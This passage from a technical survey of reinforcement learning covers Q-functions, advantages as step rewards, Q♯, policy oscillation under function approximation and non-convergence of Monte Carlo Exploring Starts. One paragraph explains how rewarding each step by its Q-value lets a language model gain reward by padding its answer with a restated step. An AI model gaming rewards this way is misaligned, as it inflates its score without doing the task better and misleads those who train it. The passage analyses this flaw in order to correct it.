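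Eysenbach and colleagues trained a one-step method on four D4RL datasets and found that, on all four, it predicted lower returns than its policy earned. One would expect this if the Q-function assumes that future actions will follow the data policy but a better policy is acting.

A method that re-estimates the Q-function many times may still learn the same policy as a one-step method, so the number of rounds alone doesn't show whose future behaviour the Q-function assumes. Critic regularization repeatedly re-estimates the Q-function but lowers its values for actions missing from the data. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that one version of this, with a table of values and a penalty of a particular strength, produces exactly the same policy as a one-step method. In their gridworld, a standard method of this kind learned a policy that moved away from the reward when the penalty was strong, and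 behaved like ordinary Q-learning when it was weak.

More recently, in *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They fit a value function to the observed returns in all the data so far, and use it to label each recorded action as good or bad for its situation. The model learns to imitate actions given their labels, and receives the "good" label when deployed. They call their value estimator "less optimal" than the usual Q-function for a new policy, but "simple and highly reliable".

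They also repeat the procedure with fresh data from the improved robot. The value function then reflects a mixture of the human demonstrations and the robot's recent behaviour, so the future behaviour it is based on moves part of the way towards that of the current policy. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

### Q-values and advantages as step rewards

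A data policy's Q-function can also serve as a reward in training. When a language model solves a maths problem in written steps, training can reward only the final answer or each step. Human labels for steps are expensive, so several research groups estimate the labels instead. They stop a solution after a step, let some policy μ finish it many times, and average the final scores. This average estimates the step's Q-value under μ. The model then learns to maximize the sum of these step rewards.

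Jia and colleagues prove that this can fail even with exact Q-values and perfect optimization. In their counterexample, the policy with the highest total Q-value has a return 1/3 lower than the optimal policy's, on a scale where the best return is 1.

The counterexample has three states. The first action leads from the start to B or C and pays nothing. In B the two actions pay 1 and 0, and in C they pay 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ goes to B and takes the worse action in both B and C, so it would earn 0 from B and 1/2 from C. There are four possible episodes:

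| Episode | True return | Total Q of μ | Total advantage of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

The highest total Q-value belongs to the episode through C, which earns 2/3. The Q-value for moving to C already includes the 1/2 that μ would earn there. When the agent then acts in C, it receives the full 2/3 on top. In a deterministic problem without discounting, an episode through states s₁, …, s_H has the total

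ΣQμ = true return + Vμ(s₂) + … + Vμ(s_H)

The extra terms are a bonus for passing through states that have high value under μ, whether or not the agent needed to visit them. If the agent follows μ, a reward at step 10 counts ten times.

With advantages, these terms cancel. Each advantage equals r + Vμ(next state) − Vμ(current state), so the value that one step adds is subtracted again at the next. Only the start is left over:

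ΣAμ = true return − Vμ(s₁)

All policies start from the same state, s₁, so subtracting Vμ(s₁) changes every total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. This is the performance difference lemma again. It holds for any μ, however bad, and it also holds in expectation for random environments.

This works only if the advantages are added up over whole episodes. Within a single state, advantages and Q-values differ only by the constant Vμ(s), so an agent that picks the highest advantage at each step makes the same choices as one that picks the highest Q-value. In the counterexample, both go to C, while an agent that maximizes the total advantage goes to B. In the two-step example, both go left, while the agent that maximizes the total advantage goes right.

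Estimated advantages are safe to use if they are accurate enough. Jia and colleagues bound the lost return by 2H√C times the root mean squared error of the estimates, plus the optimizer's own shortfall. H is the number of steps, and C measures how much more often some policy could visit a state-action pair than that pair appears in the data used to measure the error.

When language models are trained with step-by-step rewards, the remedy is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success, rather than for the chance itself. Suppose μ solves a problem 50% of the time from the start. A useful first step raises this to 80%, a second step only restates the first, and a third completes the solution. If each step's reward is its Q-value, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8 and 1, which total 2.6. Without the restatement, the total would be 1.8, so the model gains 0.8 by padding its answer.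 If each step's reward is its advantage, the rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.2, and the total is 0.5 with or without the padding.

Jia and colleagues call the Q-value approach "theoretically incorrect", which is fair as a claim about its guarantees. But a worst-case construction does not show how often real training goes wrong, and they did not test language models. The theorem also doesn't cover other uses of Q-values, such as choosing between several candidate answers. Advantages are limited in practice too, because if μ never solves a problem from any partial solution, every step before the one that completes the answer has an advantage of zero. They then give no more guidance than rewarding the final answer alone.

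### Learning the optimal values from a reference policy's returns

Language-model training usually aims to keep the policy close to a reference model as well as to increase reward. The objective is then the expected reward minus η times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities depart from the reference model's. The best policy for this objective gives each action a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(Q/η), where Q is the optimal Q-function of the penalized problem.

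Earlier methods such as controlled decoding used the same formula with the reference model's own Q-function. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, put the optimal one back in. They use a known result for deterministic environments, where the optimal penalized value is a simple average over the reference policy's returns R:

Q*η(s, a) = η ln E[exp(R/η)]

The expectation is over episodes that take action a in state s and follow the reference policy afterwards. The exponential gives high returns much more weight than low ones. When η is large, the result is close to the ordinary average, and as η shrinks, it approaches the best return the reference policy ever reaches. The environment has to be deterministic because a high return in a random environment could come from luck instead of from the policy's own choices, which a better policy can repeat.

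With a small enough η, the formula favours going right in the two-step example without a second round. If β is the reference policy, going right returns 2 in 10% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its value is η ln(0.1 exp(2/η) + 0.9). This is 0.49 for η = 1, 0.92 for η = 0.5 and 1.77 for η = 0.1. Going left is always worth 1, so going right has the higher value when η is below about 0.46. With η = 0.1, the resulting policy goes right more than 99.9% of the time. If the same formula used β's ordinary Q-values, the policy would go left more than 99.9% of the time.

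Zhou and colleagues give a nearly identical example. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1. In the other, the reference policy gets a reward of 1 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. As η shrinks, controlled decoding chooses the 0.1 branch, while their method, Q♯, reaches the reward of 1. They also state that Q♯ stays closer to the reference policy if that policy rarely takes the 0.1 branch. Their calculation leaves out the divergence from the second choice, which adds ln 20, or about 3. The claim therefore holds only if the reference policy takes the 0.1 branch less than a twentieth as often as the other.

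To collect data, Q♯ generates the first part of an answer with its current policy, lets the reference model finish it, and records the score. It then fits the whole distribution of scores at each point, not just the mean. Later rounds add partial answers that the improving policy is likely to produce, but the target stays the same because the reference model always finishes the answer.

Zhou and colleagues first tested Q♯ on finding a path through a star-shaped graph, where ordinary pre-training teaches a language model to pick the first branch at random. Among methods that adjust the model directly, REINFORCE and RPO never did better than this guess, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero. Q♯ got almost every path right, but controlled decoding did too, even though it uses the reference model's Q-function.

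The maths results were also close. Here a value model with 1 billion parameters steered Llama models with 8 billion:

| Model and test | Reference | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
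| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH of competition problems. Q♯'s accuracy gains over controlled decoding are small. On the 500 MATH test problems, a gain of 1.4 points is seven problems. Some of the gain may also come from fitting the distribution of scores, because accuracy on the validation problems fell by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH when Zhou and colleagues used ordinary regression instead. The difference in KL divergence is much larger. In every row, Q♯ moves less than half as far from the reference model as controlled decoding does.

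The form of the reward can explain this pattern. An answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, so the reference model's Q-value for a token (a short piece of text) is the chance that the model will answer correctly after choosing it. The chance of a correct answer before each choice is an average over the possible tokens, so picking the token with the highest Q-value never lowers it. At the end of the answer the chance must be 0 or 1, so if it started above 0 and never fell, it is 1. Acting greedily on the reference model's exact Q-values is therefore optimal for reward in such tasks. It fails in the two-step example because there are three levels of reward, and a certain reward of 1 has a higher Q-value than a small chance of 2.

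The optimal penalized value also rises with p, so both methods rank the tokens in the same order and differ only in how much weight they give the best one. For two tokens with success chances of 80% and 40%, and η = 0.1, Q♯ doubles the odds of the better token relative to the reference model, while the formula for controlled decoding multiplies them by about 55.

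## How the policy shapes the data used for fitting

The current policy affects the returns the agent observes and determines how often each state and action appears in the data. These frequencies set the weights μ in the regression. The weights can change the greedy action even when the true values stay the same.

### The same values with different data

In a made-up example, an agent chooses once between actions 0, 1 and 2, which are worth 2, 0 and 1. The model is a straight line with an intercept, Q = b + w × action number, so its highest estimate is always at one of the two ends. Here are the best fits for two different mixes of data:

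| Action | True value | Fit with equal data | Fit with shares of 5%, 50% and 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

The agent correctly takes action 0 when the line is fitted to equal amounts of data from each action, but it takes action 2 when the line is fitted to the other mix. Only 5% of that mix comes from action 0, the best action, so the line mostly follows the other two actions, whose values rise from 0 to 1, and misses the value of action 0 by almost 2. On this mix, its mean squared error is still only 0.30, compared with 0.63 for the line fitted to equal data.

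In the earlier one-state example, every mix of data led to the wrong action, but here the outcome depends on the mix. If actions 1 and 2 supply equal amounts of data, the fitted line gives the highest value to action 0 as long as action 0 supplies more than a ninth of the total.

A bad mix of actions in the data doesn't have to cause a lasting failure, because the agent can collect new data. An ε-greedy policy takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. If the agent follows this policy with ε = 0.1 and action 2 as the greedy action, the new fit gives values of about 1.40, 1.19 and 0.98 for actions 0, 1 and 2. The agent therefore switches to action 0, which is still the greedy action after the next fit. In some other problems, the data the agent collects are what cause the mistake.

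### Three examples that differ in the timing of rewards

Young and Sutton built three problems in which the agent makes a single choice, in state A. Going left leads through B and then D to the end of the episode, and going right leads through C and then E. The total reward is always 0 on the left route and 2 on the right, so going right is optimal. The problems differ only in when the rewards arrive along each route.

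The model has three parameters: one for A, one shared by B and E, and one shared by C and D. In each round, the agent fits the true state values of its current policy, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. It then compares the estimates for B and C and moves to the state with the higher estimate. The first step gives no reward, so the comparison doesn't need to include one.

If ρ is the probability of going right, the best-fitting numbers are

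- for B and E: (1 − ρ) × value of B + ρ × value of E
- for C and D: ρ × value of C + (1 − ρ) × value of D

B is worth 0 and C is worth 2 in all three problems. The values of D and E depend on how much of each route's reward is still to come:

| Example | Value of D | Value of E | Estimate for going left | Estimate for going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 1 | 3 | 3ρ | 1 + ρ |
| Two fixed points | −1 | −1 | −ρ | 3ρ − 1 |
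| Worst case | −1 | 3 | 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 |

In the oscillating example, an agent that always goes left (ρ = 0) estimates 0 for left and 1 for right, so it switches to right. Once it always goes right (ρ = 1), the estimates become 3 for left and 2 for right, so it switches back. It alternates forever between a policy that earns 0 and one that earns 2, which is called policy oscillation.

In the second example, data from "always left" gives estimates of 0 for left and −1 for right, while data from "always right" gives −1 for left and 2 for right. Each policy looks better than the other on its own data, so both are fixed points. An agent that starts with a random policy ends up going left when ρ is at most 1/4 and right otherwise.

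The agent has no choices left after A, so B, C, D and E have the same values under every policy. These results therefore can't come from learning the wrong policy's values. The policy changes only the weights. An agent that always goes left never visits C, so its estimate for C is the value of D, the state that shares C's number. Similarly, an agent that always goes right uses the value of E as its estimate for B.

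Young and Sutton's examples cover three of the four ways to combine a D worth 1 or −1 with an E worth 3 or −1. The loop succeeds in the fourth, where D is worth 1 and E is worth −1. The estimate is then 1 + ρ for going right and −ρ for going left, so the agent finds the optimal policy in one round from any start.

### Leaving the optimal policy

Suppose the agent in the worst-case example starts with the optimal policy, "always right". It visits A, C and E, which are worth 2, 2 and 3. The model can match all three values exactly, so the on-policy error is zero. But the model uses the same number for B and E, so it also gives B a value of 3, although B is worth 0. The agent then switches to left because 3 is higher than the value of 2 for C.

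The agent visits A, B and D under the "always left" policy, and these are worth 0, 0 and −1. The model again fits them exactly. It now gives C the same value as D, −1, which is lower than B's value of 0, so the agent keeps going left. "Always left" is the only fixed point, and it earns 0 instead of 2.

The model can represent the optimal policy, since any function that rates C above B produces it. But every such function has a mean squared error of at least 1/6 on the optimal policy's data, because it can't match both C's value of 2 and E's value of 3. Regression therefore produces the exact fit instead, which makes the agent leave.

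Starting close to the optimal policy doesn't help either. The estimate is 3ρ for left and 3ρ − 1 for right, so the estimate for left is always higher by 1, whatever the value of ρ. If the agent goes right more often, both estimates rise by the same amount.

Weighting the data differently would solve the problem. Suppose a share w of the data for each shared number comes from the state directly after A, which is B for the first number and C for the second. The estimates are then 3(1 − w) for left and 3w − 1 for right, so the agent goes right if w is above 2/3. No policy produces these weights, because going right more often raises C's share of the data for the second number but lowers B's share for the first.

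Young and Sutton suggest that keeping the weights fixed throughout training might reduce these problems, but they warn that the policy that collected the data can then limit how well the agent does. On-policy weighting also has advantages. It concentrates the model's accuracy on states that the agent reaches, and Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* derives bounds on lost performance that favour weighting grouped states by how often the resulting policy visits them. These bounds are consistent with the worst-case example, which groups states worth 0 and 3, because they depend on how well one number fits each group and so allow for large losses there.

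Young and Sutton also prove that bootstrapped targets leave the fixed points of all three examples unchanged. They see a close connection to delusional bias, which other researchers had described for bootstrapped methods, but their examples show that it can also arise with exact returns.

### Young and Sutton's experiments

The calculations above replace the whole fit and the whole policy in every round. Most reinforcement learning algorithms change both gradually, which might give the values and the policy time to adapt to each other. Young and Sutton tested this by running three such algorithms 30 times each on every example. One was Q-learning with ε = 0.05. The other two were actor-critic methods, which gradually shift a separate stochastic policy (the actor) towards actions that lead to higher values, as estimated by a learned value function (the critic). One critic learned from observed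 returns and the other from bootstrapped targets.

In the worst-case example, all three algorithms consistently ended at the inferior policy. Q-learning first moved towards the better policy, then suddenly moved away from it as its estimates became more accurate for the data. In the example with two fixed points, each algorithm reached one in some runs and the other in different runs, although some runs with the bootstrapped critic seemed to settle at neither.

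Q-learning kept oscillating in the oscillating example, while both actor-critic methods settled on a stochastic policy with roughly equal estimates for the two routes. According to the formulas, the estimates are equal only at ρ = 1/2, where both are 1.5. The agent then earns 1 on average, half of what the optimal policy earns. An agent that alternates between the two deterministic policies also earns 1 on average, so settling on the stochastic policy doesn't improve the return.

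Young and Sutton then replaced the shared numbers with a small neural network, trained as a deep Q-network (DQN), a method that combines Q-learning with a neural network and a store of recent experience. The input was a single number, and each state other than A covered its own interval on the number line, so the input was enough to tell all the states apart. But two hidden units can divide the line into only about three pieces. This is enough for the three states on either route, but fitting one route forces states on the other to share its values, much as in the original examples. Four hidden units can represent all the states well.

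| Example | Four hidden units | Two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | Good performance | Nearly equal estimates, with constant switching and lower returns |
| Two fixed points | Good performance | Many runs first approached the inferior policy, but all 30 ended at the better one |
| Worst case | Good performance, but very slow learning | 7 of 30 runs kept switching, and the rest usually settled on the inferior policy's values |

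The two-unit results match the theory in the first and third examples but not in the second, where the agent did not stay at the inferior fixed point. Young and Sutton don't know whether DQN can generally escape such points or whether this result was specific to their setup. In every experiment, they used the learning rate that worked best for the four-unit network in the worst-case example, so the two-unit network might have done somewhat better with a learning rate tuned for it.

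### Would a larger network solve the problem?

The four-unit results support the objection that these failures come from models that are too small, whereas modern networks are large. Young and Sutton partly accept this. Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, typically take up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while agents that play them can have over a million parameters, or more than 4,000 kilobytes. An agent a thousand times larger than its environment may not have to trade accuracy in one state against accuracy in another.

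They give two reasons for concern anyway. First, agents in more complicated environments will be much smaller than the worlds they act in. Second, even a very large network never fits its targets perfectly in practice, so its estimates for rarely visited states still depend on how it generalizes from the common ones. Their experiments don't test the second reason, because both networks are tiny.

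Larger networks don't necessarily make the policy more stable. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) studies how quickly the greedy action changes across many states during training, and finds more churn in networks with more or wider layers. But it argues that policy oscillation is an unlikely explanation for the churn, because these networks should be large enough to approximate any value function reasonably well. The finding is therefore a reason to expect unstable policies in larger networks, but not evidence for the mechanism in Young and Sutton's examples.

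Making a model large enough to represent Q\* does not guarantee that it will learn the optimal policy. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) gives an example with two states, two actions and a linear model with two weights. One of the features is Q\* itself, so weights of 1 and 0 represent it exactly. Gopalan and Thoppe ran a version of DQN three times from the same starting weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a suboptimal policy, and the third ended up oscillating between two suboptimal policies.

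The plane of possible weights divides into regions, one for each greedy policy. While the weights stay within a region, the policy and its data distribution stay the same, and the average update pulls the weights towards a particular point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. If the weights cross into another region, the policy and its data distribution change, and the average update pulls them towards a different landmark.

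If a policy's landmark lies inside that policy's own region, weights that get close to the landmark stay there. In Gopalan and Thoppe's example, this is true of the optimal policy and one suboptimal policy. The updates for the other two policies push the weights towards the boundary between their regions from both sides. Once the weights reach this boundary, they move along it to a point where the two updates cancel, and the greedy policy keeps switching between the two. Random noise in the data determines which of these three outcomes a run reaches.

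The same map explains Young and Sutton's three examples. In the oscillating example, each policy's landmark lies in the other policy's region. In the example with two fixed points, each landmark lies in its own policy's region. In the worst-case example, both landmarks lie in the region for going left, so updates under the optimal policy eventually move the weights out of that policy's region.

Gopalan and Thoppe also found an example, again with two states and two actions, in which Q-learning always converges to the worst of the four deterministic policies. They prove, however, that Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration converges to Q\* when it uses a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. A sufficiently flexible model therefore avoids this failure, but being able to represent Q\* doesn't make a model flexible enough. It must also be able to represent the other functions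 the agent fits while it is still learning.

### Oscillating within limits

If the weights move to a boundary and stop there, they appear to have converged, but the policy has not. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this chattering. In the oscillating example, small updates would bring both estimates to 1.5 while the greedy action kept switching between left and right, so anyone monitoring only the weights would think the run had succeeded.

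The weights often stay bounded. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (Gordon) proves this for SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning whose bootstrapped targets use the action the agent takes next. Under any fixed policy, the weights would converge to a single point. There are only finitely many greedy policies, so these points all lie in a bounded region, and the weights must end up in a bounded region too. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) adds a rate at which a version of the algorithm approaches such a region when the policy varies smoothly with the estimates.

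We can infer little about performance from either result. Gordon says his bound is too loose to give much reason to believe the estimates are useful. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policies in an oscillation may not be good, and that there is often no way to check how they compare with the optimal policy.

### What a stochastic policy changes

Oscillation depends on sudden jumps in the policy. When two actions have nearly equal estimates, a tiny change in those estimates can switch a greedy policy from one action to the other, which changes the data and then the estimates. A softmax policy changes gradually because it gives each action a probability proportional to exp(estimate/T). A low temperature T makes the agent nearly greedy, and a high one makes it nearly random.

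In Young and Sutton's examples, softmax guarantees a fixed point. One round of fitting and choosing turns the current ρ into a new ρ between 0 and 1, and softmax makes the new ρ a continuous function of the old one. The graph of this function must therefore meet the diagonal, where the new ρ equals the old one. Similar arguments work with many states and actions.

The formulas for the three examples show what the agent would earn if it repeated the full loop with a softmax policy:

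| Temperature | Oscillating | Two fixed points | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | alternates between 0.04 and 1.96 | 0.06 or 2.00, depending on the start | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.88 |

At a temperature of 0.25, the oscillating example has a fixed point at ρ = 1/2, but the agent moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. The agent converges only for temperatures above 1/2. In the second example, a temperature of 1 removes the bad fixed point, and the agent earns almost the maximum of 2 from any start.

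In the worst-case example, the agent always converges, but every softmax policy earns less than the 1 it would earn by choosing actions with a coin flip. The estimates always favour the wrong action, so the more the agent relies on them, the less it earns. The direction of the updates causes this, and using a softmax policy doesn't change that direction. Policy-gradient methods trained on observed returns can avoid this problem because they adjust the policy to increase the return directly.

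In *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, Perkins and Precup study linear models and policies that give every action at least some minimum probability. They prove that if the action probabilities respond weakly enough to changes in the estimated Q-values, the loop of fitting the Q-function and updating the policy converges to the same policy from every start, because each round brings any two policies closer together. The theorem doesn't give a threshold for how weak the response must be, since this depends on the environment. Perkins and Precup suggest starting with a responsive policy and making it less responsive if successive policies fail to get closer together.

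They also point out that the theorem guarantees nothing about the quality of the final policy. A weak response limits how much the agent can favour a better action even when its estimates are correct. The table shows this in the second example, where raising the temperature from 1 to 4 reduces the return from 1.88 to 1.16.

Fitting can still have several fixed points when the policy is smooth and close to greedy. The earlier example from *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* has two solutions under a softmax policy with a little extra random exploration. In ten runs from the same starting weights, nine converged to one solution and one approached the other. Training on data from a fixed policy doesn't reliably help either, because bootstrapped updates can then be unstable or have no solution.

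The amount of random exploration, ε, can even change which solutions the bootstrapped equation has. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (Lim and Lee, 2025) shows this with problems that have one state, two actions and one weight. In one, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.48, and the equation has no solution, one solution or several, depending on ε. In another, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.78. When ε is below about 0.1, the only solution gives the suboptimal policy, and Q-learning converges to it. With more exploration, a second solution appears whose greedy policy is optimal, but Q-learning can't converge to it because the updates push the weight away from that solution.

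## Failures without any approximation

The failures in the previous section came from models that share parameters across states or actions. A table with a separate entry for every state–action pair avoids those failures, because changing one entry doesn't change the others. But fitting such a table to observed returns can still miss the optimal policy, even if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

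The return after an action depends on what the agent does later, so the correct value of a Q-table entry changes whenever the greedy action changes. Agents also update some actions more often than others, and the estimates for rarely updated actions lag further behind these changes. As a result, a worse action can have a higher estimate than a better one.

### Monte Carlo Exploring Starts

Monte Carlo Exploring Starts (MCES) is the standard algorithm of this kind. It repeats four steps:

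1. Pick a state and a first action at random, in a way that keeps every pair coming up.
2. Take that action, then follow the current greedy policy until the episode ends.
3. Move the table's estimates towards the observed returns.
4. Make the policy greedy for the new table.

There are two main versions of step 3. Initial-visit updates change only the entry for the pair that opened the episode. First-visit updates change the entry for every pair in the episode, using the return from the first time the pair occurred. In both versions, the update is

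new estimate = old estimate + η × (return − old estimate)

where η is the learning rate. A common choice is η = 1/n, where n counts the updates to that entry so far. The estimate is then the plain average of all its returns, including returns from policies that the agent abandoned long ago.

Richard Sutton wrote in 1999 that it was hard to imagine a method "simpler or more likely to converge" than Monte Carlo Exploring Starts (MCES). In their textbook, he and Barto call its convergence "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning". Tabular Q-learning has had convergence proofs since the early 1990s, and they require little more than that the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. In *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2022), Wang, Yuan and colleagues point out that a counterexample published by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis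 in 1996 rules out an equally general proof for MCES.

### A table with two entries

*Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) gives a one-state version of that counterexample. The calculation here uses the rewards and discount factor from the paper's larger examples. The agent can "move", for a reward of 1, or "stay", for a reward of 0, and both actions lead back to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9.

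Always moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent always moves after its first action, moving first is worth 10 and staying first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it always stays after its first action, moving first is worth 1 and staying first is worth 0. Moving first is better by 1 in both cases.

Now suppose that the agent uses initial-visit updates and opens 90% of episodes with whichever action is not greedy. When both estimates are at 1.014, the average pull on each one, before multiplying by the learning rate, is:

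| Greedy action | Pull on "move" | Pull on "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.1 × (10 − 1.014) = +0.90 | 0.9 × (9 − 1.014) = +7.19 |
| Stay | 0.9 × (1 − 1.014) = −0.013 | 0.1 × (0 − 1.014) = −0.10 |

While "move" is the greedy action, both estimates are far too low, so both rise. "Stay" gets nine times as many updates, so its estimate rises about eight times as fast and soon overtakes the estimate for "move". Once "stay" is greedy, the targets drop to 1 and 0. Both estimates then fall slowly, with "stay" falling faster, until "move" is ahead again.

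One round in which "move" is greedy raises the estimates enough to cancel the decrease from 71 rounds in which "stay" is greedy. The two effects therefore balance if "move" is greedy in about 1.4% of rounds. As the learning rate shrinks, both estimates settle near 1.014, although the optimal values are 10 and 9. In most rounds the greedy policy is "always stay", which earns nothing.

More data would not help, because these are average updates with the noise removed. The number 1.014 is a mixture of returns from both policies and is not the value of either action under either policy.

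The outcome depends on the starting estimates. If the agent starts with 9 for "move" and 0 for "stay", small average updates take it to the optimal values, because "stay" can never rise above 9. If it starts with 5 and 0, it also correctly ranks "move" higher, but "stay" catches up when both are around 5.5 and the agent falls into the trap. In their own simulations with the same 90% bias, Oliviers and Vinnicombe also find that some starting points lead to the optimal values and others to a suboptimal point.

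Solving the same balance for other shares shows that the trap exists whenever the non-greedy action gets more than 5/9 (about 56%) of the updates, not only at 90%. At 60%, both estimates settle near 2.03, while at 55% the average updates lead to the optimal values from any start.

### When greedy actions get more updates

The agent in this example tries the greedy action less often than the others, whereas most agents try it more often. Oliviers and Vinnicombe built a three-state problem to show that updating greedy actions more often is not enough to prevent failure.

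The states form a ring. In each state, "move" pays 1 and leads to the next state, and "stay" pays 0 and leads back to the same state. The discount factor is again 0.9, so moving everywhere is optimal. But suppose that the greedy policy currently stays in state 1 and moves in states 2 and 3:

1. State 1 is worth 0, because the agent would stay there forever. Moving from state 3 into state 1 is therefore worth only 1. Updates lower the estimate for moving in state 3 until staying there looks better.
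2. The agent now stays in states 1 and 3. Updates lower the estimate for staying in state 1 towards 0 until moving looks better there.
3. The agent now stays only in state 3, and the same sequence starts again from there.

The mistake moves backwards around the ring. Each correction is reasonable given the current policy, but by the time the agent has fixed the mistake in one state, it has made it in the state before.

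Oliviers and Vinnicombe choose 90% of the starting pairs to keep this cycle going. While the policy stays in one state, 80% of these starts are "move" in the other two states, where moving is greedy, and 20% are "stay" in one of those two. While the policy stays in two states, all of these starts are a greedy "stay". Greedy actions therefore get at least as many updates as the alternatives in the same state. They draw the other 10% of starts uniformly from all six pairs to satisfy the exploring-starts condition. They add noise by giving each episode a 10% chance of ending after every action, which reduces the value of always moving from 10 to about 5.3.

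With initial-visit updates and η = 1/n, 99.6% of simulated runs from one set of starting estimates reached a point where all six estimates were near 1.615. The other 0.4% reached the optimal values.

The noise often pushes a run into the region where moving everywhere is greedy, and Oliviers and Vinnicombe then choose all starting pairs uniformly. The run doesn't stay there, even though moving now has the higher target and an equal share of the updates, because the learning rates differ. Moving received more updates during the cycle, so its n is larger and its steps of 1/n are smaller. With targets of about 5.3 for moving and 4.3 for staying, "stay" catches up from 1.615 if its steps are more than about 1.4 times as large.

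The averages therefore give too much weight to whichever action the agent has updated less in the past. The relevant quantity is how often an action is updated multiplied by the size of the update, not just the number of updates. The result comes from simulation, so it doesn't rule out that some of the trapped runs would eventually escape.

### First-visit updates

The textbook version of MCES uses first-visit updates, which are harder to analyse because the greedy policy influences which entries change. Oliviers and Vinnicombe extended the ring to 13 states to cover this case. "Move" still gives a reward of 1, but it reaches the next state with probability about 0.512 and otherwise ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9999.

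In the version without noise, every update uses the exact value of the current policy. No such trap was found with three states, and with four it was fragile. With five or more states, the policy can cycle indefinitely, staying in one or two states at a time. With 13 states, the estimates for both actions can be shown to approach about 1.971, getting closer with each full cycle, whereas moving is worth about 2.050 under the optimal policy.

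The two estimates are close, but the policies' returns differ by more. If the agent moves in every state except one, it never leaves that state once it gets there, so its expected return, averaged over the 13 possible starting states, falls from 2.05 to about 1.73.

For the full algorithm, which has noisy returns, the only evidence is from simulation. Oliviers and Vinnicombe ran it 40,000 times for a billion steps each. They started the runs as if the table had already received M updates for every "stay" and about 2M for every "move", with M between 3,000 and 12,000. The fraction of runs that escaped was about (2,200/M)^5.4, which is 19% for M = 3,000 and 0.01% for M = 12,000. They also extended a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps and did eight new runs of that length from M = 100,000, and none escaped.

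I find this convincing evidence that exploring starts alone do not guarantee success, although it is not a proof. It is weaker evidence about how often ordinary training would fail, because Oliviers and Vinnicombe searched for a transition probability and a rule for choosing starts that would keep the cycle going. When noise disturbs the cycle, their rule steers the run back towards it. The large starting counts also help sustain the cycle by making the early steps small. If the counts started near zero, the first few hundred noisy updates could easily knock a run out of the cycle.

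### A cycle with a proof

Chen (2026) proves in *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* that a related algorithm can fail even with noisy updates. The algorithm keeps one value estimate per state, instead of one per state-action pair, and finds the greedy action by looking one step ahead with a known model. In each round, it picks a state at random, observes a noisy but unbiased sample of that state's value under the current greedy policy, and moves the state's estimate towards the sample.

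The example has three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The states get 2%, 18% and 80% of the updates. The problem uses costs, not rewards, so lower values are better. With the noise averaged out, the estimates follow a closed loop through six policies, one of which is optimal. The optimal values are about −86, −93 and −94, but at one point on the loop the estimates are about −8.6, 0.0 and 0.5.

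The proof has two parts. In the first, a computer uses interval arithmetic, which tracks rigorous upper and lower bounds instead of rounded numbers. It verifies that the loop exists, that the six policies occur in the right order and that nearby paths approach it. Each lap reduces a small deviation from the loop to at most 63% of its previous size. The second part bounds the total effect of the noise. If the learning rate starts small enough and the estimates start near the loop, the algorithm has a positive probability of circling the loop forever and never converging.

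The proof uses a learning rate of 1/(t + N) at step t, with a large N. This rate shrinks so quickly that such a run would need more than 10¹⁴ × N updates to complete one lap. For simulations of the cycle, Chen therefore recommends a learning rate that shrinks more slowly.

The example proves that a method without function approximation can cycle forever just because some states get more updates than others, but it doesn't directly settle the question for MCES, which stores action values. Chen also sketches a proof that the example's algorithm converges if the largest update share is less than 1/γ times the smallest. This allows a difference of only about 5% when γ = 0.95, whereas the shares in the example differ by a factor of 40.

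### Equal updates within each state

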